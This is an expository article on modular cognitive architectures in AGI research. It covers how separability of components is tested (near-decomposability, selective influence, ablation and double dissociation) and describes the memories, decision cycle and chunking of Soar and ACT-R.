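# Modular cognitive architectures in artificial general intelligence research

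## What makes a component separable, and how to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, including tasks its builders never foresaw. Many AGI researchers start from a cognitive architecture, the fixed, task-independent memories, processes and connections that an agent uses to learn and apply knowledge. A modular architecture divides these into modules, components that each have their own function and a limited set of connections to the rest of the system. Other researchers train one large neural network whose internal organisation develops during training, so they have to look for any modules afterwards.

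If a general AI system has important parts, such as a memory, a planner or a set of goals, can anyone identify them and study them one at a time? If so, an engineer can examine the planner without testing the whole system in every situation, and can repair the memory without wondering what else has changed. If the parts work only as a whole, a finding about one may stop holding when another changes. Most of the tools for distinguishing these cases come from outside AI, particularly from psychologists who had to infer the parts of a mind from reaction times and brain injuries.

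### Strong coupling inside, weak coupling between

The parts of a complex system are rarely fully independent. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a weaker property, near-decomposability, that is enough for many purposes. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions among subsystems are weak compared with the interactions within them, but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem therefore behaves almost as if the others were absent. In the long run, it depends on the others only in aggregate, through their average state rather than their internal detail.

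Simon's illustration was a building with perfectly insulating outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and poor partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, and some invented numbers. Heat flows between any two cubicles in proportion to the difference in their temperatures, with a coefficient of 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 per hour across the wall. The temperature of cubicle A1 therefore changes at the rate

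1 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1) + 0.01 × (B2 − A1),

and the other three follow the same pattern. The last column gives the temperatures that someone would predict for room A after studying it alone, with the wall to room B perfectly sealed.

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Room A studied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 and 20.0 |
| 2 hours | 24.7 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 25.1 and 24.9 |
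| 24 hours | 21.9 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 25.0 and 25.0 |
| 100 hours | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 25.0 and 25.0 |

After two hours, the prediction from room A alone is off by about 0.4 degrees, an error most people would accept. After a hundred hours, it is off by almost 5. Only the sum of room B's temperatures enters room A's equations, so starting B's cubicles at 15 and 15 instead of 20 and 10 changes none of the figures for room A in the table. Raising the weak coefficient from 0.01 to 1 brings all four cubicles to 20.0 within two hours, and by then the prediction from room A alone is useless.

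Separability in this sense comes in degrees and depends on how long the system is observed. A planner and a memory that exchange one short message a minute may look independent over a few seconds but highly interdependent over a day.

Simon conceded that the property is a strong one and that very few conceivable systems have it. He still expected it to be common in nature, and explained why with a parable about two watchmakers who each build watches of about 1,000 parts. The first must finish each watch in one sitting, because it falls apart if he is interrupted. The other builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and then combines them. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that arise step by step should therefore tend to have stable parts. The argument applies poorly to neural networks,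 because training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling parts that an interruption could undo.

Simon also noted that most industries in an economy deal mainly with a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, and he had to loosen his definition to make room for it. In an AI system where every process reads from and writes to one shared store, the store is a component of the same kind. Simon also warned that complex systems that are not hierarchic may largely escape our understanding. The world may therefore look modular partly because the modular parts are the ones people manage to describe.

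### Fodor's module and Carruthers's

Philosophers of mind have often asked for more than weak coupling. Jerry Fodor set the terms of their debate in 1983 with nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. He counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that one mark, encapsulation, is more or less essential. An encapsulated component cannot draw on information held elsewhere while it processes its input. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system does not use what that person knows about their length.

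In 2006, Peter Carruthers argued that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and planning. Fodor's definition of a module was too strict for this claim, so Carruthers used a looser one, "isolable function-specific processing systems". Such a module can use some outside information as it works, but not all of it. Carruthers mainly keeps two criteria from Fodor's list, that damage to a module can leave the others more or less intact and that its internal operations are hidden from the rest of the mind.

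The looser definition fits engineered systems better. A planner that can query a memory in the middle of planning is not encapsulated, but it has its own function and a known channel through which the memory affects it. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, the looser definition explains less. Encapsulation would explain why an injury can remove one ability and spare neighbouring ones. If a component regularly uses information from its neighbours, one would expect damage to them to impair it too.

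Fodor cared about modularity partly because, he wrote, a successful science needs relatively simple subsystems that researchers can isolate and that "behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ". In his view, general reasoning fails this condition because it can draw on anything a person knows. Room A meets it for the first few hours and then fails it. A component's functional isolability is the degree to which people can study, change or remove it alone and get results that still hold in the whole system. Encapsulation and weak coupling can each make a component isolable.

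### Four things that "separable" can mean

"Study, change or remove" combines three separate properties, and a fourth, explicit representation, is often confused with them. A component is explicitly represented if someone can find it in the system's description and read its state directly. It is analysable alone if findings from a test bench also hold in the running system. It is modifiable alone if changing it doesn't affect how the other components work, and removable alone if the system loses one ability without it and keeps the rest. People who call a system modular tend to have one of these properties in mind and assume that the system has the others too.

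A component can be explicit without being separable. For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot stores its goals in a text file that lists ten deliveries, each with a priority number. The goals are explicit because anyone can open the file and read them. But the file reveals little about what the robot will do, because engineers trained the planner on thousands of such lists, and only the planner's weights determine how a priority of 7 trades off against a longer drive. The robot stops moving if someone deletes the file. If someone adds an eleventh delivery instead, the planner starts to mishandle the first ten, because none of its training lists had more than ten.

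A warehouse robot finds its position with a neural network that turns camera images into coordinates. The network is accurate to five centimetres both on the bench and on the warehouse floor, so an engineer can analyse it in isolation. However, no one can read its internal state, and improving it makes the robot perform worse. The old version placed the robot three centimetres too far to the left and the planner learned to compensate, so with the corrected version the robot scrapes the shelves.

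By contrast, the engineers can replace the wheel controller with a gentler one, and the planner and position network will work exactly as before. Nothing moves without a controller, though. Testing the controller on a bench would mislead them, because it oscillates when there is no load on the wheels, which it never does on the floor.

Another component, a small network, bends the planned path to keep the robot clear of people. The engineers trained the planner with and without this network, so they can switch it off and the robot will still make deliveries, though it will pass closer to people. They cannot interpret the network's corrections without the paths it corrects. They also cannot run it at half strength, because the planner was not trained on the kind of path this produces and starts to take detours.

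A box in an architecture diagram is thus weak evidence that a component is separable. It may show that the component is explicit, or only that its designers named it. Testing for the other three abilities requires experiments.

### Selective influence

Experimenters can test, without inspecting a system's internals, whether one of its processes can be modified alone. In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, Sternberg (2003) counts two processes A and B as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To demonstrate this, an experimenter looks for two manipulations, or factors. Factor F must change A but not B, and factor G must change B but not A.

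One of Sternberg's examples is a 1995 experiment by Smulders and colleagues, in which fourteen people saw a digit that told them which hand to respond with. The experiment varied the quality of the digit's image and whether the response was one keystroke or three. Scalp electrodes detected when the motor cortex on one side became more active than on the other. The first interval ran from the digit to that moment, and the second from that moment to the response. A poor image lengthened the first interval by 34 milliseconds (standard error 6) and the second by 1 (8). The three-keystroke response lengthened the second interval by 21 milliseconds (7) and the first by 4 (8). On this evidence, interpreting the digit and starting the response are separate processes that run one after the other.

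The two small numbers matter as much as the two large ones, and they are harder to establish. An experiment may fail to find an effect only because it was too noisy. Sternberg gives a case with six participants in which the supposedly absent effect measured 2.5 milliseconds with a standard error of 5, which would be compatible with a true effect of 15 milliseconds. A claim that changing one component of an AI system left another untouched should likewise include an upper limit on the change that the test could have missed.

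The Smulders experiment also had the advantage of pure measures, each reflecting a change in only one process. Total reaction time is a composite measure because both processes contribute to it, and an AI system's benchmark score is composite too. With a composite measure, the experimenter also needs a rule for how the contributions combine. If they add up, the effects of F and G should add up too. John Kounios found this pattern in people who listened to a series of nouns and picked out names of body parts. He varied how often the preceding word had been repeated and how closely its meaning related to that of the next word. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after a word, the two factors changed the voltage at the scalp by 2.1 and 1.3 microvolts, and their interaction was 0.01 microvolts, with a standard error of 0.3. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, the same factors interacted substantially,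 so the two processes, whatever they are, were separable only in the later period.

However, additive effects are weaker evidence for separate modules than they seem. Henson (2011) pointed out in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a reply to a later paper by Sternberg, that a single module can produce them. Suppose a blurred image and a complicated response both add to the workload of a single process, and reaction time rises in proportion to that workload. Their effects on reaction time will then be perfectly additive.

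Two measures provide a stronger test than one. Assume that each measure either consistently rises or consistently falls as the output of the supposed single module rises. Any factor that changes the output must then change both measures, so if factor F changes only the first and factor G only the second, a single module cannot explain the results. Henson's other pattern of evidence against a single module needs only one factor, with three levels. Both measures rise from the first level to the second, but from the second to the third, one rises and the other falls. A single output cannot produce this pattern, because two measures that rose together once would always have to move in the same direction. For AI, this means recording at least two things about a system, not just whether it got the task right.

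### Ablation and double dissociation

Researchers with access to a system's internals usually use ablation, a cruder method in which they switch off part of the system, or replace that part's activity with something uninformative, and see which abilities suffer. Neuropsychologists have long relied on a version of this method in which a stroke or injury causes the damage, called a lesion, so they cannot control its location.

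If an ablation ruins one task and spares another, the result is a single dissociation, which does not prove that the ablated component plays no part in the spared task. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because both use the knee and running puts more strain on it.

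The remedy is to find a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. The example below shows a possible result for an invented system that scores 95 per cent on both tasks when intact.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part A ablated | 40% | 93% |
| Part B ablated | 92% | 45% |

A difference in task difficulty cannot explain the results in this table. If task 1 were simply harder, damage to part B should also have hurt performance on task 1 more than on task 2. Both ablations are also highly selective, meaning that they harm the intended ability far more than the other one. For example, removing part A lowers the score on task 1 by 55 points and the score on task 2 by 2 points.

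Real patients have come close to such figures. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one, KT, who read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists took these two cases as evidence that reading has two routes, one that looks words up and one that applies rules of pronunciation.

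Two damaged systems show a convincing double dissociation only if each does better on a different task and also outscores the other system on that task. Suppose a lightly damaged system scores 70 on task 1 and 85 on task 2, and a heavily damaged one scores 50 and 30. Each does better on a different task, but the lightly damaged system outscores the other on both. A single shared resource can produce these numbers if performance on task 2 tolerates a small loss of the resource and then collapses, while performance on task 1 declines gradually. Bullinaria describes this as a resource artefact.

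Even a clean double dissociation does not show what the damaged part does. In a study that Sternberg discusses, participants ran their fingers over patterns of dots and judged either how rough they felt or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation over the brain's touch area impaired judgements of roughness but hardly affected those of distance. Stimulation over the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, impaired judgements of distance instead. But each task involves moving the fingers, forming an impression, picking out the relevant quality and turning it into a number, and the tasks might differ at any of these steps. Double dissociation only compares tasks, so the experiment does not test whether they divide into such steps. Sternberg's own method divides a single task into its component processes.

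### Dissociations without modules

Many theorists treated a double dissociation as almost conclusive evidence of separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, obtained one from a network that had no module for either task. The network came from Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, a study of a reading disorder in which people misread words, such as "river" as "ocean". Plaut used it to address the contrast between two patients. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. Each patient did better on a different type of word and outperformed the other patient on that type, which could suggest one store for abstract words and another for concrete words.

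Plaut's network had no separate stores for concrete and abstract words. It had 32 units for letters, which connected to 98 units for features of meaning, which in turn connected to 61 units for speech sounds, with a layer of ten hidden units at each step. Further layers of ten "clean-up" units helped the network settle from a rough pattern into the right one. The network learned 40 words, and the only difference between the concrete and abstract ones was that concrete words had more features of meaning switched on.

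Plaut then removed connections at one of two places. Removing those between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing those leading to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired performance on concrete words. Every word uses both sets of connections, but concrete words have many features and so rely heavily on the clean-up units. Abstract words have fewer features, get little help from those units, and depend more on the direct path from the letters.

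Bullinaria objects that the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two places in the network do contribute differently to abstract and concrete words, and someone might choose to call them modules. This fair objection narrows what Plaut established. The dissociation was good evidence that two parts of the network do different work, but it did not justify describing that work in the experimenter's terms, as reading abstract words and reading concrete words, which is the conclusion people usually want to draw.

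Plaut's second result is harder to set aside. Lesions of the same size in the same place had quite different effects depending on which connections were removed. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to either pathway could occasionally produce either deficit. They repeated the exercise in a simpler network with no hidden layer, in which 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten copies on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten duplicates of each, and randomly removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from these 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning mostly hurt abstract words, but at every level of damage some of the simulated patients were worse at concrete words, so damage to one set of connections produced both halves of a double dissociation. Damage to the connections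 among the meaning units hurt concrete words almost without exception.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a deficit. Malharin and colleagues counted any simulated patient that did worse on one kind of word than on the other, however slight the difference, and among a hundred random lesions some will produce a difference in the unexpected direction. Juola and Plunkett (2000) make a similar argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of a normal distribution. Bullinaria adds that small networks are especially prone to these chance effects. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single connections contributed more to an output than the sum of all contributions, because the others largely cancelled out, so losing one could change the answer unpredictably.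 With 100 hidden units this became rare. In his work with Nick Chater, the double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, and damaged networks always lost the regular items last, provided that item frequency did not confound the comparison.

Chance is most likely to mislead when a researcher has a few cases and picks the most striking. Neuropsychologists often have no choice, because patients with clean deficits are rare. People who study artificial networks can repeat a lesion a thousand times with different random choices, report the full range of results, and compare it with the effects of equally large random damage elsewhere. If the selective result falls well outside the range produced by random damage, chance is no longer a good explanation. Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure as a general principle, and that each case needs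 to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence.

### Lesions in a chip with known modules

Plaut's network lacked the modules that its lesions suggested. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose modules are undisputed, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. One part decodes instructions, a set of registers holds numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and interfere with any of them.

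The "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the system still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. For 1,560 transistors it failed in all three games, for 200 in two, and for 186 in exactly one. Another 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one too many.)

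If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the result meets the definition of a double dissociation. But it would be absurd to call the first a Donkey Kong transistor, because each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits. The three games happen to rely on these circuits to different degrees while they start up. Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for a fourth game.

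The failure came from the choice of tasks, since a game uses nearly every part of the processor at once. Poor data contributed very little, as the lesions were cleaner than any in a living brain and the record was complete. Jonas and Kording suggest that they could have learned more from the same lesions if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

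Passive observation did no better. Some transistors' switching rates closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. In a brain cell, this would suggest a role in vision, but none of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording examined had any direct connection with brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

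A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network. It has little redundancy, which is why 44 per cent of the single-transistor lesions stopped every game, whereas a large trained network can usually lose a unit without visible effect. Single transistors are also very small units in which to look for function. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they deny that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it.

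Researchers who study artificial networks can control tasks as Jonas and Kording recommend, by writing inputs that require one operation and holding everything else fixed. They still have to guess which functions to look for and what carries them out, since the part to remove may be a pattern of activity spread over many neurons.

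## Soar, whose modules are memories rather than skills

Soar is a cognitive architecture that researchers have used to build agents that control robots, play games and fly simulated military aircraft. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed it in the early 1980s to solve many kinds of problems by many methods. Newell later made it his main candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single set of mechanisms that would account for all human thought. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes the aim as building general agents whose abilities approach those of people. All Soar agents run on the same underlying code and differ only in their knowledge, which programmers write as rules and facts and the agents extend as they run.

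Soar's designers chose its modules in advance, so nobody has to search for them. It is less obvious which abilities they correspond to.

| Module | What it holds | How the agent uses it | How its contents grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The current situation, goals and intermediate results | Rules test it directly | Perception, rules and the other memories write to it |
| Procedural memory | If-then rules | A rule fires when its conditions match working memory | Programmers write rules, and the agent learns more |
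| Semantic memory | Facts | A partial description retrieves the best match | Programmers load facts, or the agent deliberately stores them |
| Episodic memory | Snapshots of past situations | A partial description retrieves the best match, with a bias towards recent ones | Soar stores a snapshot after every decision |
| Spatial-visual system | Images and three-dimensional scenes | Rules ask it to imagine, move or compare objects | Perception and imagination supply the objects |

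The memories exchange information through working memory. Each has its own area of working memory, called a buffer, where rules place requests and the module returns results. For example, to recall a room with a bin in it, a rule writes that partial description into the semantic memory buffer, and the matching room appears there. Two learning mechanisms change procedural memory. Chunking adds new rules, and reinforcement learning adjusts numbers in existing rules according to the rewards that follow an action. Neither can alter the modules or the connections between them.

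### One decision in five phases

A Soar agent acts by choosing and applying operators, which are steps such as moving a block, retrieving a fact or rotating a mental image. Separate rules propose, evaluate and apply operators. In Laird's example, an agent has to build a tower of blocks at a particular spot. An orange block already sits on a blue one there. The tower needs a green block next, but that block is elsewhere, with a red one on top of it.

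1. **Input.** Perception writes the scene into working memory as triples of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "red block, on top of, green block".
2. **Elaboration.** All the rules that match fire in parallel. One notes that the orange and red blocks are clear, meaning that nothing sits on them. Another proposes moving a block to the table if it is clear and sits on another block, so it fires once for orange and once for red. A third rejects any move that would dismantle the tower, which rules out orange. Soar stores these judgements as preferences, and the phase ends when no more rules fire.
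3. **Operator selection.** A fixed procedure, the same in every agent, reads the preferences. Only the red block's operator is left, so Soar selects it.
4. **Application.** A rule that tests for the selected operator writes a command into the motor buffer.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the command to the robot's arm, and the cycle starts again.

Conclusions from the elaboration phase last only as long as their conditions hold. If someone lifts the red block away, the proposal to move it disappears. Changes that rules make in the application phase persist until another rule removes them.

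### From a tie to a new rule

If there is another pile, with a yellow block on a white one, the proposal rule fires three times. Soar again rejects the move for orange, and nothing distinguishes the two remaining operators. This is a tie, one of several kinds of impasse. Others arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule can carry out the one Soar has selected. A programmer can prevent ties by declaring the options equally good, as the blocks program in the Soar manual does. Soar then picks one at random.

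Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a temporary workspace within working memory that records the tied operators and links to the original situation. The agent selects and applies operators there as it does elsewhere. *Part V* of the Soar tutorial, on planning and learning, explains general rules for resolving ties. These rules copy the original situation, apply one of the tied operators to the copy and evaluate the result.

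Suppose the general rules first try moving the red block in the copy, which leaves the green block clear. A rule the programmer wrote for this task marks that as a success, because the green block is the next one needed for the tower. The general rules then convert the success into a preference that marks moving the red block as best. This settles the choice, and Soar deletes the substate.

Chunking then stores what the agent worked out as a new rule, called a chunk. It traces back from the result through the rules that produced it and the working memory elements those rules tested, until it reaches elements that existed before the impasse. Those elements become the chunk's conditions. In this example, the chunk would be roughly a rule that marks a proposal to move a block to the table as best if that block sits on the one the tower needs next.

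The yellow and white blocks don't appear in the chunk because they contributed nothing to the result. Chunking replaces particular objects with variables, so the red and green blocks don't appear by name either. The next time the agent faces such a choice, the chunk fires during elaboration and no impasse occurs. However, the agent learns nothing if an outside event resolves the impasse before the agent does. In the manual's example, a child throws one of the blocks out of a window, and the agent's deliberation about it disappears.

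### What an engineer can read and change

Nearly everything in this trace is explicitly represented, so an engineer can print every triple, preference and rule, including the learned ones. The agent has less access. It cannot examine its own rules, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the statistics that Soar keeps about them, such as how recently the agent used a fact.

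The tutorial gives an example of what an engineer gains from this. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. An agent that could solve the puzzle by planning might get stuck once its programmer switched chunking on. One of the learned rules applied when the boat was on the right bank with two missionaries and two cannibals, and it rejected any crossing that took one missionary. The rule is right if he crosses alone, because he leaves one missionary with two cannibals, but wrong if a cannibal goes with him.

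The fault was in the rule that moved people across the river. It handled missionaries and cannibals separately and never tested whether both were in the boat, so chunking produced a rule that lacked this test too. Adding the test to the original rule fixed the learned one. The original rule had always moved people correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the omission, which mattered only once chunking began to learn from the rule.

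Another case in the same chapter is harder to repair. The programmer adds a rule that scores each position by the number of people who have already reached the far bank. The rule helps the agent find a solution much faster without chunking, but it hurts performance with chunking, because the score is sometimes misleading and chunking stores the resulting mistakes. In Sternberg's terms, the scoring rule and chunking interact.

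Reinforcement learning has more limited effects because it adjusts only numeric preferences, which Soar uses only when the other preferences leave a choice open. A programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move that would cause a collision, and rewards cannot teach the agent to override it.

### Where planning and language are

Soar has no planning module. The agent with the tied blocks did plan, in the sense that it imagined the result of an action before taking it, but it used rules from procedural memory and a copy of the situation in working memory. Laird writes that complex cognition requires "no additional modules for planning, language processing, or metacognition". Metacognition means reasoning about one's own reasoning, and some other architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, have a separate module for it.

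Laird illustrates the flow of information with a small task in which a Soar agent is asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw that person's sister. Rules parse the instructions using word meanings from semantic memory. The spatial-visual system rotates the image and recognises "MOM". Semantic memory identifies the mother's sister, and episodic memory supplies the last meeting with her. Without episodic memory, the agent could presumably still name its aunt but not say when it had last seen her. That ablation would isolate the role of one kind of memory, but no comparable ablation would remove language alone. The rules for parsing sentences sit in procedural memory with all the other rules, and semantic memory may hold a robot's map of its building as well as the meanings of words, so removing it could impair navigation too.

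Soar's general planning rules come in a separate file, so a programmer can remove planning from a new agent by leaving that file out. An experienced agent, however, has already converted much of its planning into chunks, which would remain if the file were deleted. The agent would still choose well in familiar situations but would stall in unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested it only on familiar problems might conclude that the file had nothing to do with planning.

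Each skill in Soar thus draws on several modules, and each module serves many skills. The video games related to the parts of the MOS 6502 chip in much the same way. Skills and modules are also related this way in ACT-R and in the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture called Sigma share.

A planner made of ordinary rules has the advantage that it can use anything in any memory and runs only when the agent doesn't know what to do. But anyone who wants to examine the planning by itself has to work out which rules took part in a particular episode, and the set of rules involved changes as the agent learns.

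### Are Soar's goals separate from its reasoning?

An agent's goals are probably the part people would most like to isolate. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) object that Soar "entangles purpose with reasoning". Its goals accumulate as the agent runs into impasses, so they come from its reasoning rather than from an independent component. They propose ReSynth, which has separate components for reasoning, memory and purpose. An engineer could replace the purpose component, called the Identity, without changing the other two.

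This objection is right about subgoals, such as deciding between the red block and the yellow one, but it is unclear how an independent component could supply them, because they depend on what the agent turns out not to know. Someone who finds a door locked only then acquires the goal of finding the key, which no separate store of goals could have listed in advance. The goal of building the tower, by contrast, comes from a programmer or an instructor rather than from an impasse.

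The criticism applies more to Soar on these main goals, because Soar has no dedicated place for them. A programmer can describe the desired tower in working memory, where anyone can read and change it. But the goal can also be implicit in a rule that halts the program when it detects the right stack, as in the manual's blocks program.

Where the programmer puts the goal also affects what the agent learns. If the goal is in working memory and the planning rules test it, chunking makes it a condition of the new rules, which stop firing when the goal changes. If the goal exists only inside a rule, the new rules contain no reference to it, and they would keep steering the agent towards the old goal even after a programmer had rewritten that rule. Rules in procedural memory also produce the agent's rewards. A Soar agent's purpose can therefore be explicit and separately modifiable, but only if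 its programmer designs it that way.

ReSynth is a conceptual framework that Eponon and colleagues have not tested, so it does not yet show that a separate component would do better. Its Identity would also direct the reasoning part's attention throughout, so the two would still interact.

### Expensive chunks

Chunking usually speeds an agent up because one rule replaces a stretch of deliberation. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) found tasks where it slowed the agent down. They ran eight tasks before and after learning, and measured how many actions the rules performed and how long Soar spent matching rules for each action.

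| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Total matching time (before learning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2-fold | 17-fold | 3.1 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5-fold | 17-fold | 1.2 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5-fold | 6.7-fold | 1.0 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.2 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.2 |
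| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.2 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

Five new rules quadrupled the total matching time on the magic square, even though the agent had far less to do. Soar has to find every way its rules match working memory before it can continue, and the agent cannot use its knowledge to end that search early.

The grid task shows how matching a single rule can take so much computation. The agent moves between points that each have four neighbours, and it must reach a point four steps away. With some guidance, it considers four options at each step, which requires 16 partial matches in all. It then learns a chunk that applies whenever a four-step path connects the current point to the destination. To test this chunk, Soar follows all four connections from the starting point, then all four from each of the points it reaches, and so on. This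 produces 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step. The 256 complete paths lead to only 25 different points.

Tambe and colleagues traced most of the matching work to attributes with several values at once, such as a "connected" attribute that lists all four neighbours. They forbade such attributes and instead gave each point four separate ones, for its neighbours above, below, left and right. The agent then learns a chunk for a specific route, such as up-right-up-right, which needs only four partial matches.

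But this chunk is much less general, and the agent needs 25 of them to cover the same destinations. For a path of *p* steps, the single general rule requires (4^(*p*+1) − 4)/3 partial matches, while the full set of specific rules requires *p*(*p* + 1)². That is 340 against 100 for four steps, and 87,380 against 648 for eight. The loss of generality also illustrates another complaint from Eponon and colleagues, that a Soar agent which has learned to handle one configuration is not guaranteed to handle its variants.

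The remedy worked in practice on the grid task, which after learning took 12.7 seconds with 17 general chunks and 3.1 seconds with 142 specific ones. Each specific chunk takes little time to match, but together the 142 roughly doubled the time per action.

Tambe and colleagues rejected the more obvious solution of having the agent discard rules that take too much computation to use, partly because a Soar agent can't inspect its rules. Other researchers tried filtering out these rules or simplifying them. According to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, these heuristic methods could not guarantee that using a rule would take less computation than the problem solving that produced it.

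Expensive chunks were rare even in 1990, when Tambe and colleagues found them in only four of several dozen tasks. Laird now reports that chunking saves far more time than it takes, and that agents with millions of items in memory still decide within about 50 milliseconds. But even a rare expensive chunk affects separability, because the whole agent has to wait while Soar tests it, although the chunk gives the right answer and leaves every other rule unchanged. That wait also depends on how much working memory contains, so a test in a small world could miss the problem.

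### What Laird considers unsolved

In 2022, Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs. He judged that Soar agents had eight of them to a significant extent, five in part and two not at all. The agents lack a sense of self because they have no explicit representation of themselves and their abilities. They also lack broad common sense, and Laird does not know whether Soar merely lacks the knowledge or whether its memories are unsuited to representing and learning it.

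Language is among the partial successes. Rosie, the best example, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a human instructor but cannot process unrestricted language. Researchers have since connected language models to Soar to supply some of the missing knowledge. Laird also lists kinds of learning that Soar lacks, including automatic learning of facts, general learning of perceptual categories, and learning to predict what will happen in the agent's surroundings.

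Laird suspects that even these ratings are generous, because a few successful demonstrations can earn a "yes" for an ability that may not extend to other tasks. The most important thing missing, in his view, is an agent that could start with the architecture and a little innate knowledge and become competent at a wide range of tasks on its own. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance and cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. After 40 years of work on Soar, he writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

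## ACT-R and the tests of its modules against human data

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has memories and rules similar to Soar's. Researchers judge Soar mainly by what its agents can do, but most ACT-R users want to explain how people think. An ACT-R model of a task should therefore take as long as people do and make the same mistakes. ACT-R's modules amount to a theory of the human mind, and researchers have tested them against reaction times and brain scans.

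### One rule at a time

*Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* lists ACT-R's eight standard modules. The visual and aural modules take in information, and the manual and vocal modules carry out actions. Declarative memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores rules. The control state, also called the goal module, tracks what the person intends to do. The problem state holds an intermediate result, such as 3*x* = 12 when solving 3*x* − 10 = 2.

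The rules in procedural memory can read and change only what the other modules' buffers hold. Each buffer holds one chunk, which is a small set of labelled values such as "first number 5, second number 2, difference 3". In Soar, by contrast, a chunk is a learned rule. When several rules match, ACT-R picks one and fires it, which takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time. The modules run in parallel, but each does one thing at a time, so the model can look at an object, retrieve a fact and fire a rule simultaneously, but it can't retrieve two facts at once.

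Suppose a model has to work out 5 − 2 and click on the answer:

1. The goal buffer holds the aim of subtracting, and the visual buffer holds the two digits. A rule that matches both asks declarative memory for a fact about 5 minus 2.
2. Declarative memory finds the chunk and places it in its own buffer. The eyes and hands can carry on with something else in the meantime.
3. Another rule matches the retrieved chunk and tells the manual module to click on 3.

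Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, whereas ACT-R has only a fixed set of buffers that hold one chunk each. Soar's unit of action is an operator, which many rules can fire together to propose, compare and apply, while ACT-R's is a single rule. ACT-R also has no impasses that open a new workspace, which makes planning harder.

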